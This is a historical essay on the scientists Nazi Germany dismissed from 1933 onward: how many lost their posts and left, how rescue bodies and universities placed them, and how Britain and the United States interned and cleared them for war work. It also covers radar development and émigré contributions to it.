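# Émigré scientists from Nazi Germany and the capability they brought to host powers

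## The dismissals of 1933 and the question they raise

Between 1933 and 1945 the Nazi government drove nearly a fifth of Germany's university teachers out of their posts, most because they were Jewish or had Jewish relatives. More than half then left the country. The physicists among them included Albert Einstein, Max Born, James Franck, Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller. Some of the exiles later worked for Germany's enemies on radar and, above all, on the atomic bomb.

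The scholars were a small part of the exodus. *Emigration 1933–1945/1950*, published by European History Online, puts the number of people who fled Nazi-controlled territory at about 500,000, including 140,000 from Austria. Scholars feature so prominently in histories of the war because of what a few of them did after they left. *Scientist Refugees and the Manhattan Project*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, calls it ironic that Hitler's pursuit of racial purity expelled people who would have been extremely useful to the Axis, above all in making the atomic bomb. There is a good deal of truth in this account, but how much depends on who left and what they could do without a rich country's support.

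### The law of 7 April 1933

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 7 April his government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. The title played on a complaint that the parties of the Weimar Republic had filled the bureaucracy with unqualified loyalists. The law let the authorities discharge civil servants "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law", in the translation published by German History in Documents and Images. Section 3 required them to retire officials of "non-Aryan" descent. Section 4 let them dismiss anyone whose political past left his loyalty to the national state in doubt, and section 6 let them retire people to simplify the administration. Nobody could appeal. Officials removed because of their descent or politics received no pension if they had served less than ten years, which affected younger officials most.

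German universities were state institutions and most professors were civil servants, so the law covered them from the first day. An ordinance of 6 May extended it to lecturers without civil-service status. A regulation of 11 April, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*, had already defined "non-Aryan" as anyone with at least one Jewish parent or grandparent. Practising Christians lost their chairs under this rule, and according to *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), in many cases their colleagues would not have known of the grandparent.

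Section 3 at first exempted officials who had been in post since before August 1914, men who had fought at the front, and those who had lost a father or a son in the First World War. President Hindenburg, a wartime commander, had insisted on these exemptions, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*. Ministries could still use section 6 against exempt officials, and some left without waiting to see whether they would. Among those who left were Franck, a Nobel laureate, and Fritz Haber, the chemist who had helped to develop Germany's poison gas during the war.

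The exemptions ended for good with the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935. (The Holocaust Memorial Museum dates their end more loosely, to the time after Hindenburg's death in August 1934.) An ordinance under one of those laws, the Reich Citizenship Law, forced the remaining Jewish officials to retire by 31 December 1935. Its definition of a Jew was narrower than the one used in 1933, since it required three Jewish grandparents, but it removed the exemptions that had protected these officials.

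Two more waves of dismissals followed. At the end of 1936 the government forbade officials with Jewish spouses to fly the Reich flag, and in April 1937 the Interior Ministry concluded from this that such officials ought to retire. In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria and applied the same rules there, and the University of Vienna lost 45 per cent of its teaching staff. After the pogrom of November 1938, those who had lost their posts but stayed could see that more than their careers was at risk. In *Science in Exile*, the historian Brinson (2006) writes that the Nuremberg Laws, the annexation and the pogrom each gave the exodus new urgency.

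Some people told the regime that it was losing valuable scientists. Max Planck, the physicist who presided over the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's main research organisation, asked Hitler to halt the dismissals. By Planck's later account, which Brinson retells, Hitler answered that he had nothing against Jews, only against Communists, but that all Jews were Communists, and then worked himself into such a rage that Planck could not go on. Appeals based on a scientist's usefulness occasionally succeeded. Friedrich Tobler, a Dresden botanist with a Jewish wife, kept his chair because he was an expert on fibres and because the army and Göring's economic planning office supported him. The Nazi governor of Saxony kept demanding his removal, and finally dismissed him in March 1945, two months before the Red Army arrived.

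### How many lost their posts, and how many left

Tobler's case comes from the fullest count of the dismissals, which the historians Grüttner and Kinas published in 2007 as *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945*. They started from the work of Edward Hartshorne, an American sociologist who in 1937 had counted 1,145 dismissals up to April 1936, or 14.3 per cent of the teaching staff in German higher education. Brinson cites a similar estimate of over 1,200 between 1933 and 1935, and adds that about half of those dismissed emigrated. She puts the number of German-speaking émigré academics at around 2,000 by the summer of 1939. That total appears to be based on the register of a British rescue society, which listed 1,370 scholars from Germany, 463 from Austria and 107 from Czechoslovakia.

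Grüttner and Kinas used university and ministry files to extend the count to 1945. At the 15 universities with reliable data, 901 of 4,358 teachers (20.7 per cent) lost their posts. The other eight universities had mostly lost a smaller share, so Grüttner and Kinas estimated 18.6 per cent for the whole country, or 19.3 per cent including those who resigned in protest or disgust. A 1956 study gave a figure of 39 per cent, which later works repeated for decades even though it included people who had died or changed jobs in the ordinary way.

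Of the 901, a total of 560 emigrated and 337 stayed in Germany. The regime killed 38, and 36 took their own lives. Other countries therefore gained a good deal less than Germany lost.

The losses were also uneven. Berlin and Frankfurt lost more than a third of their teachers, while Tübingen lost 4 per cent. By Waldinger's count, Göttingen, then among the best places in the world to study physics, had lost 9 of its 21 physicists and 10 of its 17 mathematicians by the end of 1934, but none of its 17 chemists.

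### What a citation share measures

Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) cites a 2016 study that found that the 15 per cent of physicists who lost their university posts in the dismissals accounted for 64 per cent of all German physics citations. Waldinger examined much the same question in a 2009 paper and arrived at a lower figure. He listed every physicist, chemist and mathematician with the right to teach at a German university, collected their articles in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, and counted how often other authors cited each article in the fifty years after publication.

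| Field | Scientists, early 1933 | Dismissed 1933–34 | Their share of articles | Their share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 287 | 39 (13.6%) | 20.5% | 39.4% |
| Chemistry | 466 | 61 (13.1%) | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| Mathematics | 224 | 41 (18.3%) | 31.1% | 46.8% |

Both results indicate that the physicists the regime expelled were, on average, far better than those it kept. Six of the fifteen past or future Nobel laureates in Waldinger's physics sample were among those expelled. But the two shares, 39 and 64 per cent, differ widely even though the headcounts behind them are nearly the same. The gap has to come from the choice of papers and citations, or from a few heavily cited people who are included in one count but not the other. Citations are concentrated on a few scientists, so a share of this kind is sensitive to which people and papers are counted. The 64 per cent is best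 read as the top of a range, and it does not hold for German science as a whole, as the row for chemistry shows.

A citation share measures how much later authors used a scientist's papers. It is a decent guide to standing among scientists, and most of the people at the top of Waldinger's ranking are famous, but it is a poor guide to what a country can build. The papers in his sample all predate 1933, several years before nuclear fission was discovered. They don't show whether the scientists who wrote them could design a reactor or run a factory, and engineers who could do these things may have published little. The fifty-year window also includes citations from the 1950s and later, when many of the émigrés had students and large laboratories in America, so some of the score may reflect what their new countries did for them. By any measure, much of Germany's scientific talent stayed, including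 Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics.

### Where the physicists went first

In 1936 the Notgemeinschaft, an association of exiled scholars, compiled the *List of Displaced German Scholars* to help academics who had lost their posts find work at universities abroad. It published the list jointly with the Academic Assistance Council, a British rescue body, and the council's American counterpart. The editors circulated it discreetly because some of the people listed were still in Germany. Physics Today traced where 126 of the 129 physicists on the list first found work after leaving the country for good. Britain received 36 and the United States 30.

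The other 60, nearly half, went elsewhere. Turkey sought German astronomers and experimental physicists for its new universities. Two men helped start experimental physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Gerhard Herzberg, who later won a Nobel Prize, went to Saskatchewan. Hans Hellmann, a pioneer of quantum chemistry, chose the Soviet Union, where Stalin's police executed him four years after he fled Germany.

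These are only first moves, so they understate the American share. Teller, for example, is counted under Britain, though he worked on the bomb in the United States. Many early posts were temporary, and German conquests from 1939 set off a second migration from the countries where émigrés had first found refuge. Waldinger finds that the largest group in each of physics, chemistry and mathematics ended up in the United States.

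The list has faults as a source. Grüttner and Kinas found scholars on such lists who had never lost their posts, and Waldinger had to use other sources to find just under a fifth of the dismissals of 1933 and 1934. Still, the list includes 129 physicists, while Waldinger's own table counts only 39, mainly, it seems, because he left out junior researchers who did not yet have the right to teach. Figures for the number of physicists lost can therefore differ widely even when each is quoted accurately.

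### Who counts as an émigré

Which scientists count also depends on the claim being made. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History mentions eleven who fled Europe: Einstein, Bethe, John von Neumann, Szilard, Franck, Teller, Rudolf Peierls, Klaus Fuchs, Enrico Fermi, Joseph Rotblat and Stanislaw Ulam. If the claim is that Hitler's dismissals gave the Allies their bomb physicists, only seven of them count, or eight with von Neumann. Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, left Fascist Italy in 1938 after it had adopted its own racial laws. Rotblat and Ulam came from Poland on the eve of the German invasion. Von Neumann is a doubtful case because he had held a post at Princeton since 1930 while keeping his place in Berlin.

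The case of Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian who divided his time between Berlin and Princeton from 1930, raises the same doubt. He is on the 1936 list, and Waldinger counts von Neumann among the dismissed. Both inclusions are correct, because both men lost positions in Germany. But each had already partly left, and America would probably have gained much of their work even without the dismissals. Von Neumann is also the most cited mathematician in Waldinger's data, so the 46.8 per cent in the table depends partly on a man whom the United States had begun to hire three years before Hitler took power.

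An émigré scientist can sensibly be defined as any scientist or engineer who left Germany, or a country under its control or influence, because of Nazi persecution or the threat of it. This includes people like the chemist Fritz Paneth, who was lecturing in Britain in early 1933 and decided not to go home. A definition based only on the law of 1933 would leave out people who fled the same persecution from Vienna or Prague, while one that included every European scientist who reached America in those years would count ordinary academic migration as flight from the Nazis. Fermi belongs only if one regards Italy's racial laws as a product of German influence, which is arguable. Because he went on to build the first nuclear reactor, any claim about what the émigrés contributed should be stated both with and without him.

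The dismissals raise the question of how much of the capability Britain and the United States had by 1945 came with the émigrés, and how much the two host states added. Capability, in the sense that matters in a war, is what a state can build or do with its knowledge, people, industry and money together. Émigrés brought their knowledge and themselves, but the rest had to come from the host state, the country that took them in and gave them posts. The destinations of 1933 give some reason to doubt that the people were enough, since Turkey hired German physicists too. The question also bears on what exiled AI researchers could achieve if a regime had used AI to make itself irremovable and no country with comparable means remained to receive them.

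## How dismissed scientists found posts and were cleared for war work

To work on radar or the bomb, a dismissed physicist needed someone abroad to pay him and, once the war had begun, needed his hosts to trust him with secrets. Private committees and universities found most of the posts, choosing people largely on academic reputation. Governments decided whom to trust, largely by nationality. Neither criterion had much to do with what a person could contribute to a war, and several of the émigrés who later mattered most nearly failed one of them.

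### Who paid for the posts

The British cabinet discussed the dismissals on 12 April 1933, five days after the law. Ministers hoped to secure distinguished Jewish scientists, doctors and artists for the country, both for their knowledge and for the good impression this would make abroad. They also agreed that taxpayers should not pay for any refugee, however eminent, so the money had to come from universities, charities and companies.

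William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, and his colleague Lionel Robbins were on holiday in Vienna that spring when they read the first list of dismissals. On their return, they asked the school's staff to give up a percentage of their income for displaced scholars. One college could not support many people, so they sought national backing for what became the Academic Assistance Council, and the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford agreed to be its figurehead. Brinson describes the council as a kind of employment exchange. It wrote to every vice-chancellor in the country asking for places, and paid small grants to scholars while they looked for permanent posts. A married academic received £250 a year and a single one £182, which was barely enough to live on. By May 1934 the council could report 178 placements, mostly in temporary research posts. Cambridge had taken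 31 people, and Oxford and University College London 17 each.

The council, which became the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning in 1936, had 2,541 names in its records by 1945. A name in the records does not prove that the scholar received a grant or a post, but the total is sometimes treated as a count of rescues. Holton (2002), reviewing the book *Hitler's Gift* under the same title, gives 2,541 as the number of refugees the society registered, then quotes the book on the achievements of "the 2600 … rescued". The society's report for 1946 recorded only 600 of these scholars as still in Britain, where many had stopped on their way to other countries.

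Some of the most valuable placements bypassed the council, and a good deal depended on who was in charge at each institution. Imperial Chemical Industries paid for a group of eminent refugees, chiefly at Oxford. The Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann had travelled to Germany to look for colleagues who had lost their posts, and he transformed physics at the university by bringing back Franz Simon, Nicholas Kurti, Heinrich Kuhn and Kurt Mendelssohn. Henry Tizard, who ran Imperial College in London, had studied under the same Berlin professor as Lindemann and could have used the same connections. He told the council that Imperial could offer laboratory space to outstanding men but no money, and by May 1934 it had taken three people.

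In America, the Emergency Committee gave grants to colleges that agreed to employ a refugee, and raised most of its money from foundations. According to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, about 6,000 scholars and professionals appealed to the committee, and it helped 335 of them.

The Rockefeller Foundation, which had financed much European research between the wars, usually paid half of a refugee's salary if a university paid the rest. By the end of 1936 it had granted $532,181 for 151 scholars, or about $3,500 each, according to JTA's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation*, a news agency's account of the foundation's annual report. By 1945 it had spent nearly $1.5 million on 303 people, twelve of whom had won or would later win a Nobel Prize.

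When Germany overran France in 1940, Joseph Willits, the Rockefeller Foundation's director for the social sciences, proposed to "shop for the best" scholars and to do it "cold-bloodedly". Thomas Appleget, its vice-president, worried that people would confuse "the hardboiled desire to save intellect" with the desire to save lives. The foundation went ahead, and the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Refugee Scholar Program* lists its conditions: a candidate had to be outstanding, in his productive years, in some danger, likely to improve American scholarship, and sure of a teaching post for at least two years. Of the 89 scholars this later programme selected, 52 reached America and took up posts.

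The Notgemeinschaft, the exiles' own association, had little money and worked mainly as a broker. Its founder, the pathologist Philipp Schwartz, went to Turkey in the summer of 1933 and negotiated a block of professorships with the government, which was rebuilding the university in Istanbul. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) counts 51 émigré academics who worked in Istanbul at some point between 1934 and 1945, second only to Cambridge, with 57.

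Adding up these bodies' totals would count many scholars more than once, because they lived on successive grants from several of them. The Rockefeller Foundation's report for 1936 gives a better picture of the whole effort after four years. Of 1,639 scholars who had lost their posts, 835 had found positions abroad, 432 of them apparently permanent.

### What former colleagues were worth

Refugees who already had a post abroad helped others to find one. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He received dozens of letters asking for help. He got his former colleague Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge and then a permanent one in Kentucky, and eventually brought him to New York.

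Becker and colleagues tried to measure how much such contacts mattered. They compiled a roster of 1,370 academics of Jewish origin who had lost their posts in Germany, and traced the whereabouts of 1,327 of them. By January 1939, 74 per cent had emigrated, and by January 1945, 81 per cent. The corresponding figures for Germany's Jewish population as a whole were 31 and 51 per cent. (Grüttner and Kinas's figures imply a lower emigration rate, 62 per cent, probably because they include people dismissed for their politics, some of whom could stay in Germany at less risk.)

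Becker and fellow economists counted each person's ties to early émigrés, meaning Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city as that person between 1929 and 1933 and had left Germany by January 1935. People had about eleven such ties on average. The economists adjusted for where each person had worked and in what subject, because a scholar whom several departments had wanted would have more ties and would also find it easier to get a job abroad. The remaining differences came from who had happened to overlap with whom. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for instance, left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and was among the early émigrés, so mathematicians who had joined Göttingen before 1930 had one more tie than those who came afterwards.

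The researchers also used the exemptions in the 1933 law. Whether a man lost his post at once or only after the Nuremberg Laws depended on factors such as whether he had come under fire in the First World War. These factors had no bearing on how employable his colleagues were, but they affected how soon he left and could start to help them. The number of colleagues dismissed in 1933 and 1934 can therefore serve as what economists call an instrument, because it affects how many early émigrés a person knew and should affect that person's own chances only in this way.

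On this estimate, ten more ties to early émigrés made a person 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939, about the same effect as having worked abroad before 1933. Becker and colleagues also created 1,000 fictitious networks by reassigning people's subjects, and none produced an effect as large. The benefit went to those still in Germany at the start of 1935, fewer than half of whom had left by 1939. For them, ten more ties raised the probability by nearly 14 points, although this figure is less secure because staying until 1935 was partly a choice.

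Contacts made only a modest difference to whether natural scientists and doctors got out, 3.5 points compared with 14.8 in the humanities and social sciences. This is probably because foreign physicists read German journals and could judge a German physicist for themselves, while a historian who had published only in German needed someone to vouch for him.

Ties to early émigrés seem to have made more difference to where people went. Across all fields, ten more ties to early émigrés in Britain or the United States were associated with a 43-percentage-point higher probability of moving to one of those two countries and a 30-point lower probability of moving anywhere else. The size of this effect is doubtful, because ten is nearly twice the average number of such ties and the economists could not use their instrument here, since early dismissal predicts that someone left but not where he went.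 The direction is easy to believe, though, and suggests that the posts British and American universities found in 1933 and 1934 kept attracting people for years, at the expense of other host countries.

### Who was left out

Selection by reputation favoured established scholars. In Becker and colleagues' data, the tenth of scholars with the highest standing were 11.5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939 than the lower half. But much of the later war work was done by people who were early in their careers when Hitler took power. In April 1933 Bethe was 26, and Peierls and Teller were both 25. The Jewish Chronicle's *Well Worth Saving*, a review of Laurel Leff's book of that title, mentions that George Washington University was advised not to hire Teller. It hired him anyway. The committees could not know which of the less famous applicants would later do important work,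 and they rejected a great many.

Szilard was nearly one of the losses. In 1934 he looked for a London laboratory where he could study nuclear reactions. The physicist G. P. Thomson at Imperial College showed little interest and insisted that any results be open to publication. Szilard refused because he wanted to keep his work from the Germans. Patrick Blackett at Birkbeck College told him that a government might fund such fantastic ideas in Russia but not in England. Szilard eventually found a place at Oxford.

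Others had laboratory space but no income. The chemist Eugen Glückauf worked at Imperial without pay before he obtained a grant of £120. The mineralogist Günther Nagelschmidt got no grant, despite a glowing report from his head of department, and had to give up his work there. British universities had recently cut staff and salaries, and Peierls recalled that almost the only vacancies came from resignation, retirement or death. The university teachers' union supported academic freedom in principle but worried about its members' promotion prospects. Antisemitism also made posts harder to find on both sides of the Atlantic. A. Lawrence Lowell, Harvard's president in 1933, had earlier tried to introduce a quota for Jews.

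Women, who made up only 4 per cent of Becker and colleagues' sample, were no less likely than comparable men to leave Germany, but they had particular trouble getting posts. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Princeton rejected women altogether. Charlotte Kellner, who studied infrared spectra, came to Imperial College in late 1933 and lived on a series of small grants. Thomson wrote to the Academic Assistance Council that her work was of high quality, but that a university post for her was neither probable nor especially desirable, given how many British subjects could fill it. In 1936 the council urged her to become a translator. A Rockefeller grant allowed her to stay, and she became a lecturer in 1945.

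American immigration law was a further obstacle. Ordinary applicants had to wait, often for years, for a place under the small national quotas. The Immigration Act of 1924 exempted professors with an American job offer by granting them "non-quota" visas. The Nation's *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy* notes that, in principle, these visas had no cap. But The Arts Fuse's *Refugee Scholars* explains that applicants had to prove both that they had been teaching in their home country and that a teaching job was waiting in the United States. The rule suited established professors but was of little use to young researchers who had never held a teaching post, or to anyone dismissed too long before.

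Officials could also refuse people who met the conditions. Leff wrote for The Page 99 Test (2020), a website where authors discuss their books, that the State Department played an essential part in denying non-quota visas to professors. Holton blames Breckinridge Long, the assistant secretary of state, for having American consulates make visas as hard to get as possible. It is unclear how many scientists these obstacles kept out. Leff told Inside Higher Ed that precise numbers are difficult to get, partly because the immigration service's records have gaps.

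Even a visa did not guarantee escape. Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel laureate in medicine, had an American visa and a post waiting at the University of Pennsylvania in the summer of 1940, but the armistice with Germany forbade German citizens to leave France. A relief organisation smuggled him and his wife out, and they crossed the Pyrenees on foot. Hedwig Kohn, a physicist from Breslau and one of eight scholars Leff follows in her book, was still stuck in Germany when the war began. She got out through Sweden in 1940 and later taught at American women's colleges.

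### Enemy aliens in Britain

When Britain went to war in September 1939, every German and Austrian in the country became an enemy alien, regardless of their views on Hitler. The Home Office set up 120 tribunals, which had sorted them by supposed risk by the end of the year. Category A meant internment, category B restricted such things as travel and owning a camera, and category C was for genuine refugees, who could live much as before. The tribunals made many mistakes, which could take months to correct. Refugees were exempt only if they had already become British, and few had. The insect physiologist Gottfried Fraenkel was naturalised in time. Kellner had applied, but the authorities stopped processing most applications when the war began.

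For some months this arrangement harmed few scientists. Then, in May 1940, Germany invaded the Low Countries and France, and British officials began to fear that spies would arrive posing as refugees. The government interned the men in category B, and by the end of June it had extended internment to men in category C. Aberystwyth University's *Internment* puts the number interned at about 28,000, most of them Jewish refugees, and Holton gives 27,000. Some camps held refugees alongside committed Nazis.

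The government shipped some internees overseas. The *Dunera* took more than 2,500 people to Australia, and soldiers on board robbed them of watches and wedding rings. In July a German torpedo sank the *Arandora Star* on its way to Canada and killed more than 700 people. Max Perutz, a chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, and Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, who both later worked on naval radar, were among those deported to Canada.

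Scientists whom the police had not arrested could still lose their work. On 3 June 1940 Imperial College, on government instructions, ordered Kellner out of all its buildings. By early June it had barred eighteen staff and students, including the theoretical physicist Nicholas Kemmer, who soon worked on the British bomb programme. Kellner couldn't use the library to earn a little money by summarising German papers. Later that year the government narrowed the ban to rooms used for highly confidential work, and she returned.

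After the sinking of the *Arandora Star* turned opinion against internment, the government began to release people. A white paper that summer listed eighteen grounds for release. One covered scientists and scholars "for whom work of importance in their special field is available", so an internee needed an employer who would ask for him. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, set up a tribunal to put cases to the Home Office, using information from the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. In July it won approval for one of its first releases, that of the fuel expert Paul Rosin. By October 1940 about 5,000 internees of all kinds were free, and by 1942 fewer than 5,000 remained in the camps.

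Rosin went back to Imperial College and joined a team that used petrol burners to clear fog from airfields so that returning bombers could land. The head of his department had gone to the Home Office in person to ask for him. His case shows how quickly official attitudes could change, and that release depended on the same connections as finding a post had.

### American rules and the case of Einstein

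When the United States entered the war in December 1941, President Roosevelt declared German and Italian nationals, including refugees, enemy aliens under a law of 1798. They had to register, give up short-wave radios and cameras, and ask permission before they travelled, but the authorities interned only those they considered dangerous. By contrast, the government detained people of Japanese descent on the West Coast en masse, and most of them were American citizens.

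Austrians who had registered as Austrian rather than German did not count as enemy aliens, nor did Italians from October 1942. Until then Fermi, who was directing experiments towards the first reactor, needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago. Citizenship gave surer protection, but it normally required at least five years' residence, which favoured early arrivals. Bethe, who had come in 1935, became a citizen in March 1941, nine months before Germany and the United States went to war.

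American officials considered émigrés' politics as well as their nationality. In July 1940 Army intelligence advised against giving Einstein secret work because of his pacifism and his support for left-wing causes. He became a citizen that October, but this did not change the judgement. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had a colleague ask Einstein for help with a theoretical problem in separating uranium isotopes. Einstein sent back an answer, but Bush would not tell him enough to take it further because of the attitude of Washington officials who had studied his history. The Navy was less concerned and employed him as a consultant on explosives from 1943. His absence probably made little difference to the bomb project, since he was over sixty and nuclear physics was not his field.

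Szilard might have been a much greater loss. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the new head of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to sign it.

### The price of keeping people out and of letting them in

Excluding refugees from war work wasted much talent, though mostly only for a time. Tizard, who had changed his mind about the refugees by late 1939, proposed a committee to draw on their technical knowledge. Two of its members were interned, and the physicist R. V. Jones recalled that it took months to get them out. In 1942 the mathematician Sydney Chapman complained that skilled refugee scientists had been digging potatoes while the war effort was short of such people. Others were excluded for longer. Dennis Gabor, a Hungarian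 physicist who had fled Berlin, later won a Nobel Prize for inventing holography. His biographers report that his employer, the engineering firm British Thomson-Houston, kept him off its secret war work because he was a foreigner and put him in a hut outside the security fence.

The waste from excluding people is hard to measure, because they often did other valuable work. The British kept Otto Frisch and Peierls off radar as enemy aliens, and they turned to uranium instead. Suspicion also extended beyond enemy nationals. When Marian Rejewski, the Polish mathematician who had first broken Germany's Enigma cipher, reached Britain in 1943, the British did not let him work on it.

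The case of Klaus Fuchs is the best argument for such caution. He had joined the German Communist Party as a student, fled in 1933, and studied physics in Bristol and Edinburgh. A tribunal exempted him from internment in 1939, but the government interned him in the general round-up of 1940 and sent him to Canada. He was back in Britain by early 1941, and that spring Peierls, who needed a good theorist, recruited him to work on the bomb. Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union the same year. He became a British subject in 1942, joined the British team in the United States at the end of 1943, and in June 1945 handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design closely. Historians commonly estimate that espionage shortened the Soviet programme by a year or two, with Fuchs the most important source. Fuchs also did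 useful calculations for the Allied project, on both uranium separation and the plutonium bomb.

Fuchs's spying does not mean that Britain should have kept the refugees out. Britain had interned him because he was German, which was irrelevant, and soon released him. MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report that he was a communist, but gave it little weight because it came from the German consulate in Bristol. The Americans relied on British assurances about him. Checks on nationality would not have stopped Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and were both born in New York.

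More patient screening was possible, at least against German agents. *The Detention of Non-Enemy Civilians Escaping to Britain* (Photiadou, 2021) examines a London camp where, from 1941, MI5 questioned civilians arriving from Allied and neutral countries. About 34,000 people passed through it. MI5 held fewer than 300 of them for longer, confirmed 50 as enemy agents, and is known to have missed three. But a man like Fuchs, who had lived in Britain for years and was genuinely opposed to Hitler, could have passed such questioning. Screening by political history would have been more likely to stop him, but it had already excluded Einstein, who was not a spy. Applied strictly, it would also have excluded J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed Los Alamos. He had many communist friends and relatives, and in July 1943 Groves overrode his own security officers to clear him.

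## Radar: a host invention that émigrés improved

Émigrés improved radar after Britain had already developed it. Radar was among Britain's most closely guarded secrets when the war began, so officials were especially reluctant to let enemy aliens work on it. Rudolf Kompfner, one of the first émigrés known to have joined the work, started in September 1941. By then Britain had used radar to defend itself in the air battles of 1940, invented the device that made the later sets possible, and given that device to the United States.

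### How radar works, and why the wavelength matters

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo from anything they hit. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the delay gives the distance. If an echo returns after 100 microseconds, the waves have travelled 30 kilometres there and back, so the object is 15 kilometres away.

The pulse has to be short because the receiver can't pick out a faint echo while the transmitter is still sending. Physicists who studied the upper atmosphere in the early 1930s used pulses of about 200 microseconds, which would have hidden any aircraft within 30 kilometres. The pulse also has to be powerful. Goss, Hooker and Ekers report in *Radar History* that British engineers expected an aircraft to return only a tenth of a billionth of a billionth of the transmitted signal.

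Finding the direction of an aircraft is harder. An aerial concentrates the waves into a beam, whose width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. A dish 0.75 metres across is about as large as would fit in the nose of a night fighter. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, its beam is 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.13 radians wide, or just under 8 degrees. Ten kilometres away the beam is about 1.3 kilometres across, but an operator can fix the bearing more closely than that by swinging the dish to find the strongest echo.

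Britain's first airborne sets worked at about 1.5 metres. At that wavelength, the same 0.75-metre dish gives a beam width of 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 radians, or 115 degrees. The formula is unreliable when the dish is smaller than the wavelength, but it correctly indicates that such a dish hardly forms a beam at all. Getting the 8-degree beam at 1.5 metres would require a dish more than 11 metres across.

A wide beam from an aircraft also strikes the ground, and the ground echoes hide any other aircraft further away than the ground. A night fighter at 3,000 metres could therefore detect a bomber only within about 3,000 metres. Centimetre waves largely removed this limit and made it easier to detect small objects near the surface of the sea, such as a submarine's conning tower.

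### What the hosts had already built

Many people had noticed radio waves bouncing off ships and aircraft before anyone built a radar set. Early in 1935 the British Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of the National Physical Laboratory, whether a "death ray" could stop an aircraft's engine or injure its crew. He dismissed the idea, but he and his colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that radio waves could locate an aircraft. On 26 February they used a BBC transmitter to detect a biplane 12 kilometres away.

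The British government funded the work at once. Goss and colleagues explain that in Germany and the United States, radio engineers made the first sets and then had to persuade the armed forces that they were worth the money. By 1939 Britain had Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that could detect aircraft more than 100 miles away. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the stations let the outnumbered Royal Air Force keep its fighters on the ground until the last moment and then direct them to the attackers.

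Germany's radar was technically at least as good as Britain's. Its Freya sets gave early warning of aircraft and its Würzburg sets aimed anti-aircraft guns, while Britain's Chain Home used wavelengths of many metres and spread its signal across the whole sky in front of it. The radar historian Louis Brown judged German equipment to be about a year ahead of American equipment. Britain's advantage lay in the control rooms and telephone lines that turned radar reports into orders for pilots. The Germans did not realise how well this system worked and did not concentrate their attacks on the radar aerials.

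Engineers in all these countries knew the advantages of centimetre waves, but none of them could generate the waves with enough power. The best American tube, the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimetres. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two British physicists at the University of Birmingham, invented the cavity magnetron, which soon produced kilowatts. The magnetron is a copper block with a ring of cavities around a central hole. Electrons leave a heated rod in the middle, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the mouths of the cavities. There they give up energy to electrical oscillations, somewhat as blowing across the top of a bottle makes it sound. By August British researchers had used a magnetron to follow an aircraft in flight.

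Soviet engineers had built a similar magnetron some years earlier but made little use of it. Britain could use its own quickly because it already had radar engineers and government funding for their work. But after the fall of France it was short of industrial capacity, and in September 1940 it sent a mission led by Henry Tizard to Washington, with permission to disclose any British secret in return for American ones. The mission brought a magnetron, and Bell Telephone Laboratories measured its output as about 15 kilowatts at 10 centimetres, seven times what Bell's best tube could produce at the much easier wavelength of 40 centimetres.

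The Americans decided within weeks to set up a laboratory to exploit it. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got its first contract, for $455,000, in October. It had about 30 physicists by mid-December and 3,897 staff in August 1945, and its government contracts totaled $106.8 million. Equipment designed at the laboratory, most of it built by industrial companies, accounted for about $1.35 billion, nearly half of what the United States spent on radar during the war. One of the laboratory's radar sets directed the guns that shot down V-1 flying bombs over Britain, and another let American bombers find their targets through cloud.

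The laboratory recruited mainly American physicists who had worked on particle accelerators and were used to high-frequency equipment. Its director, Lee DuBridge, came from the University of Rochester. Isidor Rabi, who led its research, was born to a Jewish family in Austria-Hungary, but his parents brought him to New York as a baby, more than thirty years before Hitler took power. None of the people who took the decisive steps, from Watson-Watt to DuBridge, was a refugee from the Nazis.

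### Refugees in naval radar

Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, both from Vienna, met on their first night of internment in 1940. After they returned from Canada, Bondi began a doctorate at Cambridge. The physicist Maurice Pryce found him a place in the Royal Navy's radar research, where he started on 1 April 1942. That year the Admiralty moved the work to a school it had taken over at Witley in Surrey. *The Witley site* (Gould, 2019) contains recollections from people who worked there.

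Bondi became deputy to the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who ran a small theory group. He persuaded the authorities to take Gold as well, although Gold had a very poor engineering degree and had been working as a farm labourer and lumberjack. Gold arrived in November 1942 and turned out to be unusually good at both theory and experiment.

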